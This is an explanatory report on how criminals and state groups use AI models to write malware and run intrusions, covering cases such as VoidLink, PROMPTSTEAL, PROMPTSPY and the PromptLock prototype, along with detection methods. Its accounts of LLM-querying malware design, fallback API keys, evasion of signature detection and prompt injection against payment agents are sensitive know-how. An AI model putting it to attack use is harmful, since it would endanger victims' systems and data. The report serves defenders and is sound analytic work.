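# How AI speeds up malware development and cybercrime, and why automation and broad tool permissions raise the risk

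## How cyberattacks and the criminal trade work, and what an AI agent is

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, spy on, damage or disable computers that belong to someone else, often to extort money from their owner. Security researchers call the people and groups behind such attacks threat actors, whether they work for profit, for a state or for a cause. Most rely on malware, software written to steal, spy, damage or extort. Since AI chatbots reached the general public in 2022, threat actors have used AI models to write malware, draft fraudulent messages and sort stolen files. More recently, they have also used them to carry out whole parts of a break-in.

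The same technology also makes victims more vulnerable. Organisations now install AI programs that can read mail, change files or approve payments, and an outsider who manages to steer one can use whatever access its owner gave it. Both problems are easier to understand with some knowledge of how an ordinary intrusion proceeds, who does the work, and how an AI model can act on a computer.

### The stages of an intrusion

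Criminals often start with whichever systems they find open, whereas spies pick victims for what they know. A criminal who extorts a dental supplies wholesaler with two hundred employees had probably never heard of the company beforehand. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an account of how attackers abused the company's Claude models, describes suspected affiliates of the data-theft collective ShinyHunters who collected exposed access keys in bulk, tested which ones still worked, and used those to break into the organisations they belonged to.

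An intruder usually needs a credential or an exploit to get in. A credential is a password, key or token that proves a user's identity to a system. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to do something the system's owner did not allow. Software makers fix flaws as they learn of them, so exploits work best against customers who have not yet installed the fix, or when they use a zero-day, a flaw that attackers know of before the software's maker has a fix. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that exploits were the way in for 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated in 2025. Voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee into giving access, accounted for 11%, and email phishing for only 6%. At the wholesaler, a caller who claims to be a sales manager locked out of her account persuades the help desk to reset the password.

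The intruder now holds one ordinary account on a network he has never seen. He reads the staff directory and shared folders, and looks for servers, backups and more credentials. The sales manager's account cannot open the customer database, so he uses an administrator's password he finds in a file on a shared drive. Moving from the first machine broken into to others on the same network is called lateral movement. It takes time, and it requires judgement because no two networks are alike. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days overall and 122 days in espionage cases.

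Next he copies the customer records to his own server, deletes the backups and starts the ransomware, malware that encrypts files so that the owner cannot open them without the attacker's key. He leaves a note demanding money for the key and for keeping the records private. The second demand now puts more pressure on victims, according to *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the yearly assessment of online crime by the EU police agency Europol, because companies have become better at recovering lost data and a backup cannot undo a leak. Even so, a record low of 28% of victims paid in 2025, though the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,565. Ransomware groups took about $820 million that year. These figures come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, and are reported in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*.

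Defenders describe all this using ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE. Its section on company networks lists 15 tactics (an attacker's aims, such as lateral movement) and 227 techniques for achieving them, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, an Anthropic study (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), pointed out that the catalogue had no entry for an AI system that links the stages of an attack by itself. Four months later, the October 2026 version added techniques that involve AI.

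### Cybercrime-as-a-service

One person rarely does all of this work. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, traces how the work came to be divided. In the 1980s, a small number of skilled enthusiasts built their own tools. Larger communities formed in the 1990s, and beginners began by running other people's tools with little idea of how they worked. The tools were hard to use, so buyers needed help, and sellers found they earned more by selling the tool and the help together as a service. This grew into cybercrime-as-a-service, a trade in which criminals rent or sell tools, access and labour to one another.

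The man who phoned the wholesaler's help desk may therefore have been an initial access broker, who breaks into companies and sells the access. His customer may have been an affiliate, a criminal who carries out attacks with ransomware that somebody else maintains. Europol says a public ransomware service can include, besides the malware, a site for publishing stolen data, help with negotiating, and channels for laundering the money. The operators take a cut of each ransom. At Qilin, a dominant service in 2025, affiliates keep 80 to 85%. LockBit, which police took down in 2024, came back in September 2025 with a version that costs about $500. Another group, DragonForce, assembles its malware from the leaked code of two older gangs. For an extra fee, it will analyse the stolen files and draft scripts for threatening phone calls. Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025.

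Access to victims' networks is also cheap. The Record cites an estimate by the security firm Darkweb IQ that the average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, because sellers have flooded the market with low-grade access. Chainalysis attributes the glut partly to AI and partly to infostealers, malware that collects saved passwords from infected machines. Prices alone can't show how much each contributed. The criminal trade had already lowered the skill needed for attacks before AI could have contributed much. *Ransomware extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), observed that renting ransomware had removed the need for advanced knowledge of computing.

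A criminal who turns to AI for malware could often have bought or copied it instead. Using a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, Hughes and colleagues found that people with little skill got less out of AI coding tools than out of ready-made scripts. Their evidence doesn't cover state hackers or serious organised crime. The finding also may not apply to groups like Cl0p, which Europol describes as a closed gang with a record of exploiting zero-days. Such gangs write their own malware and sometimes their own exploits, so their alternative to AI is skilled labour.

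The prices suggest that AI would help the others more with tedious work than with writing malware. A model that writes one more file-encrypting program saves an affiliate a few hundred dollars. Administration, customer management and turning the proceeds into spendable money are harder to buy ready-made, and Hughes and colleagues name this work as a main obstacle to growth. Reading through a terabyte of stolen documents to find the embarrassing ones is the same sort of work.

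### From language model to agent

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. Its output is only text, whether that is an answer, a letter or computer code. With a chatbot, a person reads the output and decides what to do with it.

An AI agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps by choosing actions, using tools and reading the results. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* distinguishes an agent from a chatbot by its loop, in which it plans, acts, checks the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs to ask for input. To let the model act, developers train it to write certain requests in a fixed format, such as a request to open a named file. Software around the model detects these requests, carries them out and adds the results to the text that the model receives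 next.

That surrounding software is the harness: it gives the model its tools, memory and instructions and keeps it running. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report from the United Nations University, defines it by four functions. The harness stands between the model's output and any outside action, keeps track of the state of the work from one call of the model to the next, limits which actions the model may take, and stores memory and records outside the model. (Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for the agent's instructions and guardrails, and counts tools separately. Liu's broader sense is more useful for security, because it takes in the place where a request turns into an action.)

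Suppose the dental wholesaler installs an agent to process supplier invoices. The harness sends the model its instructions and the first unread email. The model outputs a request to open the attachment, and the harness opens it and returns the contents. The model then requests the matching order, finds that the sums agree, and outputs a request to schedule a payment. Before acting on that request, the harness checks its settings. Anthropic lists three common settings for any action: always allow it, ask a person first, or block it. If the payment goes through, the harness records it, and the model moves on to the next email.

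Those settings, along with the accounts and passwords the wholesaler has connected, make up the agent's tool permissions, meaning what it can technically read, change, run or send. An instruction never to pay more than $5,000 is weaker than a permission, because the model may misread it or follow contrary text that an outsider has planted in an invoice (a trick called prompt injection). If the agent's bank login cannot release more than $5,000, the limit holds whatever the model writes. Six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain write in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce". Their advice starts with least privilege, the rule that a program or person gets only the access its task needs.

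A harness also changes how much a model can do. Liu cites an early experiment in which GPT-3.5, by then an older model, solved 48.1% of the problems in a standard programming test when it answered once, and 95.1% inside a loop that let it work in repeated steps. GPT-4, a stronger model, did worse without a loop than GPT-3.5 did with one. Attackers can get the same benefit by building their own harness around a commercial model or downloading one. Anthropic reports that freely available attack frameworks now reproduce much of what a suspected state-sponsored group had built for itself in 2025.

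### Degrees of involvement, and uplift

The term "AI-enabled attack" covers several kinds of attack, which differ in who decides the next step. The intruder at the wholesaler might use a chatbot only as an assistant, asking it to explain an error message or improve the script for his phone call, and do everything else himself. He might instead give an agent the stolen password and tell it to map the network, then read its findings and tell it which server to try. In that case, AI carries out stages of the attack under his direction. Or he might give an agent a list of companies and a goal, and come back later to see what it has collected. The agent then works without a person choosing each step, although he still chose the victims and will decide what to do with the data.

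A single attack can mix all three, so the label fits a stage better than a whole operation. Using an agent product doesn't determine the label either. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Four in five had misused Claude Code, the company's coding agent, yet 69% sought help with developing malware and other tools in advance, and only 6.5% used a model for lateral movement. By contrast, in most of the operations described in Anthropic's September 2026 report, AI executed or orchestrated the work while people set targets and reviewed the results. These findings are compatible because Anthropic selected the two sets of cases differently. The September cases are, by its own description, the most notable and novel it found, while the 832 accounts are a wider group, chosen because the company had enough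 detail to classify them. Both sets are limited to what Anthropic could observe on its own service.

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than the same attacker would without it. This is different from how much of the attack the AI carries out. Anthropic looks at uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth. Roughly, speed is how quickly an attacker gets from one stage to the next, scale is how many victims he can handle at once, and depth is how far he gets into each victim's systems and data. AI can increase one of these without increasing another. An agent that sends the same fraudulent message to a hundred times as many people adds scale but no depth, while one that explains an obscure database to an intruder who has already reached it adds depth at a single victim.

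The difficult part of the definition is "without it", because nobody can observe what an attacker would have done without AI. Anthropic judges that some of the lone operators it caught ran campaigns that a year earlier would have taken many skilled people. The company could see what its model did for them, but not what they would otherwise have bought, copied or given up on. An affiliate with $500 to spend could rent a kit, so the AI's help should be compared with that kit rather than with having no tools. Attempts to measure uplift directly have to construct that comparison.

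According to Kutscher, the median time between a first break-in and the hand-over to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The faster hand-over is in a sense the work of machines, but Kutscher attributes it to a change in how brokers do business. They increasingly install the buyer's preferred malware during the original infection, so there is almost nothing left to hand over. Mandiant did not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

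## Writing malware with AI coding tools

A program that copies a company's customer records to a criminal's server works much like one that backs them up. Both search folders, read files, send them over the internet, try again when the connection drops and log what happened. Much of malware development is therefore ordinary programming, so tools that help programmers work faster also help malware developers.

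### The ordinary part of the work

IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes a typical example, a script probably written by an AI model that the company's researchers found during a ransomware attack in early 2026. The script sent the attackers' server a signal every 30 seconds to show that it was still running. Every 50 seconds it checked for new commands, ran them, returned the results and kept a log. The remote support software that company help desks use has the same functions.

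A malware developer has to divide the program into parts, find out why it crashes, test it after each change and write instructions for its users. The developer may also have to translate it into another programming language so that it runs on a different kind of computer. Coding models do well at these tasks partly because their training data include a lot of public code that does similar things. The tasks also provide quick feedback. When the program crashes, the developer can paste the error message into a chat, or an agent can read it directly, and the model then proposes a correction. In a translation, the old version shows what the new one has to do. An agent can also write tests at the start and rerun them after every change, which catches many mistakes before a person looks at the code.

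The criminals in the forum posts that Hughes and colleagues collected use the tools in much the same way. Those who can already program ask a chatbot instead of searching the web or checking a cheat sheet. From January 2026, many forum members started using Claude, still mostly for generic code. Beginners complained that they got nothing useful out of it, and complaints about AI-written projects becoming hard to maintain grew more common. One user explained in 2024 that someone who doesn't understand code can't tell which part has broken and will struggle even to ask a chatbot to fix it. In posts up to December 2025, Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a model discovering a new vulnerability or making malware much more effective.

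After writing malware, an attacker still needs a way into a victim's network. The group in IBM's case got in by tricking somebody into running a malicious command, a step that didn't depend on the AI-written script. The attacker also needs servers to send instructions and receive stolen data, at addresses that defenders haven't blocked. Once inside, the attacker has to judge which machine holds the valuable records, whether anyone has noticed the intrusion, and when to act. A model that wrote the program weeks earlier had no information about that network. An agent connected to the network can make some of these decisions, but that is a different use of AI from writing code in advance.

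### VoidLink

The best evidence that AI can produce advanced malware comes from Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), which describes a toolkit for controlling hacked Linux servers, including those in the cloud. VoidLink has a program that hides on the victim's machine, more than 30 add-ons for particular tasks, and a server that the attacker uses to control it all. The security company's researchers began studying it after somebody uploaded a copy in December 2025 to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus programs. It seemed so well built that they took it for the work of a coordinated team over several months.

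Then they found that the developer had left a folder publicly accessible on a server. It held source code, test results, an elaborate plan for three development teams, and files that TRAE, an AI coding environment from the Chinese company ByteDance, creates automatically. Those files preserved parts of the developer's instructions. The three teams probably existed only in the plan, which an AI model had written.

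The developer gave the model an outline and a small amount of existing code, and asked for a detailed plan with coding rules. An agent then wrote the software in stages. Each stage ended in a working version that the developer could test by hand and return to if the next stage went wrong. The earliest plan is dated 27 November 2025 and allows 20 weeks, while the full set of documents describes a 30-week project. A test report from 4 December describes a working program of more than 88,000 lines.

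The code follows the written rules almost exactly, and the dates leave too little time for anyone to have typed it. Check Point Research also gave the recovered plans to a model in the same coding environment, and the model produced code similar to the original in structure and content. That experiment shows that the method works, but the instruction files on the server are better evidence that the developer used it.

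The evidence that a single person developed VoidLink is weaker. In January, the company's researchers wrote that one individual was "likely" behind it. By March, Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) presented this as fact, although it described the same evidence.

The one-week figure also needs qualifying. Researchers at Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, traced VoidLink victims back to September 2025, two months before the earliest plan. They say the recovered documents concern version 2.0 and the earlier victims had version 1.0. If so, the developer spent that week on the second version of malware that already worked. The output is still remarkable because the AI rewrote all of the starting code, but the one-week figure doesn't show how long one person with an AI tool needs to get from an idea to working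 malware.

AI also seems to have played no part in the break-ins. The group that used VoidLink entered its victims' systems with credentials it already had, or through flaws in server software, and Cisco Talos saw no sign of AI tools at that stage. Its researchers could not rule out that some of the activity was a red-team exercise, in which an organisation has people attack it as a test. VoidLink records everything its users do and has a view-only role, features that a firm accountable to clients and lawyers would want more than most criminals would.

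### A seller who depended on Claude

VoidLink's developer evidently knew a lot about security, but Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a ransomware seller who apparently did not. The seller, based in Britain, had advertised on dark-web forums since at least January 2025, asking $400 for the program alone, $800 for a kit with a control panel for managing victims, and $1,200 for a tool for disguising programs from antivirus software. In exchanges with Claude, the seller appeared unable to write the encryption or fix faults without help, yet Anthropic's analysts judged the ransomware capable.

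Anthropic could see what the seller asked its model to do, so there is little doubt that AI wrote much of the product. The exchanges are weaker evidence of how skilled the seller was, since competent programmers also hand over work they could do themselves. Anthropic did not report the build time, sales figures or any victims. Hughes and colleagues read forum posts, so they would have missed the seller's dependence on AI unless the seller had mentioned it.

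The prices are close to LockBit's, so a buyer gained little that the market didn't already offer. The seller benefited more, because they could enter a trade that used to require a programmer.

The same report describes another developer, a Russian speaker who knew the inner workings of Windows well but left most of the implementation to Claude. Samples of this developer's malware appeared on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude generating the code. Anthropic took uploads from Russia, Britain and Ukraine as a possible sign of attacks on real victims, but developers may also upload their own files to see whether antivirus programs recognise them.

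### The price of being detected

Espionage groups have traditionally had to pay skilled people to replace their tools once security companies learned to recognise the files. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that this cost had fallen for a Russian group it calls GTG-20006, whose AI agents rebuilt its malware after security products detected it. The company concluded that AI had shifted the cost back to defenders. They still have to find each new version and write a detection for it, while the attacker spends very little to make the next one.

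This argument is plausible, but Anthropic gave no figures for how long a rebuild took, how often it succeeded or what defenders spent in response. It also claimed that capable attackers can now get past detections faster than defenders produce them, but qualified this with "at least in theory".

The argument is strongest for detections that recognise a particular file. Rewriting a program changes the file, but the new version still has to start itself, contact a server and copy data out, and security software can watch for those actions. To avoid this behavioural detection, an attacker has to change what the malware does, which is harder than changing how its code is written. IBM recommends that defenders prioritise behavioural detection. Arctic Wolf, a security company that sells detection software, advises combining it with machine learning and file signatures, and still considers signatures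 an essential first layer.

### Signs of AI authorship

Anthropic has records of what people ask its models to do, and VoidLink's developer left evidence of AI use on a server. Most analysts have only the malware and must work out from the code whether an AI wrote it. Huntress, another security company, tries to do this in *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* with a script from an intrusion on 3 June 2026.

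The attacker had logged in to a company's Windows server with stolen credentials, and within minutes ran a script that listed the network's users, computers and groups. About half an hour later, the attacker brought in a legitimate file-transfer program that criminals often use to steal data. Huntress describes this as a familiar kind of attack in which AI helped with one step. Its analysts don't report who wrote the script or how long it took to write.

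They rebuilt the script from the server's logs and called it undeniably AI-generated. Its title ended in "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that somebody had pasted errors into a chatbot until the code worked. The script tried five ways of finding the network's central server, where a human author would probably have chosen one or two. It printed its progress in several colours and summarised the results in a formatted web page, which an attacker has no obvious need for. It also contained an example server name the attacker had forgotten to replace.

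In *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, Zorz (2026) interviews Lindsay Kaye of the security company HUMAN Security, who also looks for tidy comments above every function, uniform log messages and emoji. Kaye notes that such comments are good practice in ordinary software but that malware authors seldom bother with them. Kaye warns, though, that not all code with these features comes from an AI. Placeholder names, for example, appeared in malware long before chatbots, because the people writing it copied examples from the internet and forgot to change them. Several signs together are stronger evidence than one, and an AI very probably wrote Huntress's script, but "undeniably" is too strong for a judgement based on style.

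Correctly judging that AI wrote a script does not reveal the script's purpose. Network administrators ask chatbots for scripts that list the users and computers on their own networks, and such a script could have the same comments, colours and web page as the attacker's. Huntress's analysts knew the script they examined was malicious because an intruder had run it.

The method can also miss malware that AI wrote. Many programs go through a compiler, which turns the programmer's code into machine instructions and discards the comments. Analysts can partly reconstruct the code, but much of its style is gone. IBM expects AI authorship to be far harder to spot in compiled malware than in scripts. It was easy to spot in the script from IBM's own case. The comments wrongly described the script as able to alter its own code, and it contained an unused function. IBM's researchers called the script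 mediocre and suspected that a less advanced model wrote it. One of them said the mediocrity is "likely temporary", according to IT Brew's *AI-generated malware off to a sloppy start for ransomware actors, IBM says* (2026).

VoidLink is the clearest case in which examining malware failed to reveal AI involvement. Experienced analysts thought a human team had written the program, and they learned otherwise only because the developer was careless with a server. Check Point Research now advises defenders to assume AI involvement even where they see no sign of it. That may be sensible for planning a defence, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how much malware AI has written.

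Statistical methods might pick up subtler habits than emoji, such as how an author arranges a program. But *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) points out that most studies comparing human and AI code use a single model or a small set of models to represent all AI. A classifier built that way may learn the habits of those models and fail to recognize code from others.

### What a count of flagged files can show

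Arctic Wolf has searched for such signs on a large scale. Its researchers wrote rules to detect the traces that AI models tend to leave in code, and ran them on several malware repositories. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the rules matched 22,331 distinct files. The company concluded that AI-assisted development had become a routine part of attackers' work. A rule for emoji in batch files (simple Windows scripts) produced the most matches, 30% of the total, and a rule for emoji in other code produced another 9%.

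Interpreting the total requires knowing how many files the researchers searched and how often their rules match code that no AI wrote. Arctic Wolf published neither number. If the repositories had received a million scripts that year, all written by humans, and the rules had wrongly matched 2% of them, the count would have been 20,000.

The real error rate may be far lower, since some of the traces are hard to explain without AI. The researchers picked 92 scripts to read closely, and more than half had file names that began with the name of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model. Other files contained the citation markers that DeepSeek adds to answers based on a web search. These cases show that some malware authors use AI and don't remove the traces. But the researchers chose the 92 scripts for their variety and distinctive marks, so the sample can't show how often the rules were wrong about the other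 22,000. The total could be too high or too low, because it may include human work and leaves out AI-written programs whose authors removed the traces.

Signature-based antivirus software did not flag 39% of the files. Arctic Wolf reads this as a sign of new or deliberately evasive malware, but some of these files may have been harmless or too broken to do damage. The researchers found scripts that could never have run, because they tried to load a well-known password-stealing program as if it were a component written in another programming language. The file count also doesn't measure the number of attackers or victims, since one author can produce dozens of versions, and many may never reach anyone's computer.

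Arctic Wolf's researchers could link only 1.4% of the files, about 300, to known groups or targeted attacks. They attribute the overwhelming majority to "unknown or lower-skill actors", but some of the unknown authors may be skilled. The researchers note that AI gives the work of different authors a similar style, which removes some of the clues analysts use to tell a state-backed group from a beginner.

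The monthly figures don't show a steady spread either. Matches rose from 155 in February 2025 to 1,441 in March, an increase Arctic Wolf links to DeepSeek's release of its R1 model on 20 January. That link is hard to check without data from before February. Matches peaked at 2,454 in August and fell to 1,321 by February 2026. Attackers' use of AI may have levelled off, or newer models and more careful users may have left fewer of the marks the rules detect.

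About 8% of the matches came from a rule that detects programs that contact an AI model while running. This is separate from using AI to write malware, and a person could have written all the code in those programs.

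## Malware that consults an AI model while it runs

Some malware contacts an AI model while running on a victim's device and depends on the replies to do part of its work. Malware written by a model usually doesn't need the model to run.

The malware sends a model information about the infected device, such as a list of its files, along with a request that the attacker wrote in advance. The model returns an instruction or a short piece of code, and the malware carries it out. Some designs then send the result back to the model and repeat the process. The malware acts as a crude harness for the model, which supplies the commands. With conventional malware, the attacker writes the commands into the program beforehand or sends them from a server while watching what happens.

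### The cases from 2025

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, warned that somebody posing as a ministry official had emailed malware to government bodies from a hacked account. CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) calls the program LAMEHUG, while Google calls it PROMPTSTEAL. The malware gathered basic facts about the computer, searched three common folders for documents and sent what it found to the attackers. CERT-UA linked the emails, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Russia's special services control.

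PROMPTSTEAL got its commands from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes this as the first time the group had observed malware querying a language model in live operations. Neither organisation said how many computers PROMPTSTEAL infected or what the attackers took.

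The model contributed little. The two requests that Google published contain no information about the victim's computer and ask for the same routine commands every time, which a competent programmer could have written straight into the malware. Fixed requests also leave attackers little room to change tactics during a break-in without sending new malware, an advantage that IBM's threat researchers suggested, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*. The researchers also suggested that such malware may be harder to detect, which is more convincing because a scanner can't find commands that aren't yet in the file.

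Google's analysts found another program, PROMPTFLUX, in June 2025. Its developer wanted Google's Gemini model to keep rewriting the malware so that antivirus software would not recognise it. One version was meant to be rewritten every hour. But the developer had switched off the function that would replace the old code. The analysts classed the program as experimental and judged that it could not yet compromise a device or network. But they had seen QUIETVAULT used in real operations. It steals software developers' access tokens, then uses AI tools already installed on the infected computer to search for more secrets.

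PromptLock briefly looked like the most serious case, although nobody had used it on a victim. In August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, while noting that it was probably a proof of concept. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* reported that researchers at New York University had built it and uploaded it to VirusTotal during final testing.

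*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that contains written requests to an AI model instead of finished attack code. The model surveys the machine, picks out sensitive files, decides whether to copy, encrypt or destroy them, and writes the code to do so. It also writes a ransom note. The researchers tested the prototype on a simulated personal computer, company server and industrial controller, each with ten sensitive files planted among harmless ones. They used two open models from OpenAI, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

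On average, the models found six or seven of the ten files. They did worst on the controller, at 38% and 48%, perhaps because a file that keeps a machine running looks less valuable than a payroll record. The attack code worked on 90% of the files the smaller model selected and 96% of those the larger one selected.

A full run would have cost about $0.70 at OpenAI's GPT-5 prices at the time. Raz and colleagues argue that such low costs would make it worthwhile to extort small victims whom gangs now ignore. But their test began after the break-in, covered a single machine and left out lateral movement, negotiation and payment. Compared with rented ransomware, the model adds the ability to read files, choose the ones that matter and refer to them in the ransom note.

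### PROMPTSPY and CLOSEDQUORUM

HONESTCUE, another experimental piece of malware, prompts Gemini for code that downloads and starts more malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) attributes it to one person or a small group, probably still testing the idea.

The same month, ESET reported PROMPTSPY, Android malware whose main purpose is to let criminals watch and control the screen remotely. It uses Gemini for one minor task, keeping itself in the phone's list of recent apps so that the owner can't easily close it. The steps for doing this differ between manufacturers, so a fixed sequence of taps often fails. PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of the screen, taps where Gemini instructs, and sends back a description of the new screen, repeating this until Gemini confirms that the app is locked in place. Unlike PROMPTSTEAL, it therefore adapts to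 the device it has infected.

It's unclear whether PROMPTSPY has had any victims. ESET had not seen it on its customers' devices and thought it might be a proof of concept. But ESET also found two things that a proof of concept would be unlikely to need, a website that had probably distributed the malware and a fake bank page in Spanish. These suggested a campaign aimed at Argentina.

Google's analysts later concluded that the AI component had a wider purpose. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) notes that the malware supplies the goal separately from the rest of the request, so its developers could reuse the component for other tasks on the phone. The design is evidence of their intent, but the analysts did not report any such use. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its app store.

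The newest case is CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that Cisco Talos described in September 2026. It queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before choosing its next action, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). The models have more control here than in PROMPTSPY. Nobody has confirmed that CLOSEDQUORUM has been used in an attack, according to Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026).

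### Unit 42's study of 405 samples

Individual discoveries don't show how common such malware is. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) tries to measure how much malware with any connection to AI reaches real targets. Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, gathered 405 distinct files from VirusTotal, published research and the company's own malware-analysis service. It deliberately used broad criteria, which included even cryptocurrency miners whose only connection to AI was "ChatGPT" in their file names.

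Only 12 of the files, or 3%, appeared on customers' protected computers between December 2024 and June 2025. Between 15 and 20, or about 4%, turned up in a separate check of files that customers' systems had forwarded for analysis.

Unit 42 sorted the files that never reached a customer into three categories but did not publish the share of each. The largest was proofs of concept and research code, including some ransomware with a payment address from which nobody could collect the money. Another was known samples that companies and testing services had submitted to check their own defences. The last was conventional malware that used an AI brand as bait.

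Most of the 12 files that reached customers were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that a model probably helped to write. (Unit 42 counts seven versions in its text but lists eight files.) Another was a fake recipe app that turned up at more than 50 organisations, so even a few files can reach many targets.

The 3% figure is weak evidence about malware that contacts a model while running. Unit 42 did not describe any of the 12 files as contacting a model, and its records stop in June 2025, a month before CERT-UA's warning about PROMPTSTEAL and well before anyone reported PROMPTSPY. Unit 42 concluded that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes". That fits FunkSec, but in PROMPTSTEAL the model wrote the commands that the malware executed. The study supports a narrower conclusion, that up to mid-2025 a large collection of AI-related samples was a poor guide to what this company's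 customers faced.

A program that contacts a model may gain nothing from it. In an earlier analysis by the same team, summarised in Securitricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026), a password-stealing program included calls to GPT-3.5 that served no working function, which the analysts called "AI theater". A second program used a model to assess whether the computer was safe to infect before installing its main payload.

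### Where the design breaks

Malware of this kind stops working properly if it can't reach its model. An attacker could avoid needing a connection by installing the model on the victim's device, but models are large. The New York University program takes up about 10 megabytes. Even at four bits per parameter, the smaller model used in the tests would need 10 gigabytes, a thousand times as much. An attacker can instead run the model on a rented server, but the malware then depends on that server's address, which defenders can block.

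A commercial AI service avoids this problem but requires a key, which identifies the account making each request. If the provider cancels the key, every copy of the malware that relies on it loses access to the model at once. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* describes this dependence as a source of fragility. Google says it disabled the accounts and other assets behind both PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY.

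Malware developers have begun to plan for losing access to AI models. PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen keys, PROMPTSPY can receive a new key from its operators, and CLOSEDQUORUM can continue if one of its four services becomes unavailable. These measures slow a shutdown but create other dependencies. PROMPTSPY must reach the attackers' server to get a replacement key, and CLOSEDQUORUM's operator has to maintain access to several providers, any of which might notice the requests.

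Defenders can also look for the malware's requests to the AI model. In one test, Raz and colleagues measured less than 30 kilobytes per second of network traffic, so the volume alone would not reveal the malware. Many office programs now contact AI services too, but an unfamiliar program doing so is more suspicious. The researchers recommend that organisations allow connections only to approved AI providers and inspect the traffic on those connections.

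The files also often contain clues, such as AI keys and prompts. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro's *LABScon25 Replay* describes how their team at the security company SentinelOne searched VirusTotal for files with built-in AI keys. They found more than 7,000 files with over 6,000 different keys, but most were harmless programs whose authors had exposed a key. The team therefore also searched for prompts and used a model to judge whether they were malicious. This led to MalTerminal, which used GPT-4 to generate ransomware or a remote-control tool and may be the earliest known program of its kind. The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone deployed it. Markovic (2026), in *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*, reports that Cisco Talos has since released CAIRN, a free framework for finding malware that uses AI.

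Generating different code on each run both helps and hinders the attacker. In the New York University tests, no two pieces of generated code were identical, which makes it hard to write a signature for them. But the attacker can't test the code before releasing the malware, as a developer of ordinary ransomware can, because the model hasn't written it yet. The larger model always produced correct encryption code. The smaller one did so in only one of the eight runs in which its encryption program worked at all. The researchers thought an attacker could allow for most of the errors when decrypting, but in rare cases the files might be impossible to recover, so the attacker couldn't restore them in return for a ransom. In another run, the larger model refused to write code that would display private files, so the ransom note lacked personal details.

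Researchers at the security company Netskope also found that malicious code written by language models was very unreliable, according to TechRadar's *Experts tried to get AI to create malicious security threats*. Newer models may write better code, but GPT-5 tended to produce harmless alternatives in those tests. ESET thinks safeguards in AI models are probably slowing the spread of this kind of malware.

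### Whether it is a new class of threat

Google's analysts have described the trend differently across reports. In November 2025, they wrote of a "new operational phase of AI abuse". In February 2026, they said they had seen no "revolutionary paradigm shifts" from experimental AI malware, and in May they presented PROMPTSPY as a sign of a shift towards autonomous attacks. These statements are easier to reconcile if we separate what the malware can do from how often people use it.

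The designs have clearly advanced. PROMPTSTEAL requested standard commands, PROMPTSPY responds to what is on the screen, and CLOSEDQUORUM lets several models choose its next action. Of the programs described here, however, only PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT are confirmed to have been used in real operations, and both date from 2025. ESET's report on the first half of 2026 still called such malware rare. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* found that attackers who delivered malware in that period relied more on familiar techniques than on new capabilities.

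The main argument for treating this malware as a new class of threat is that existing defences might miss it. Raz and colleagues report that their prototype attacked only files it classed as valuable, so it produced none of the heavy disk activity by which security software often recognises ransomware. But it encrypted only nine files in the run they measured. A criminal who wanted to shut down a company's operations would have to encrypt many more, which would make the activity easier to detect. The researchers suggest monitoring access to sensitive files and planting decoys, both of which work whether a person or a model chose the target.

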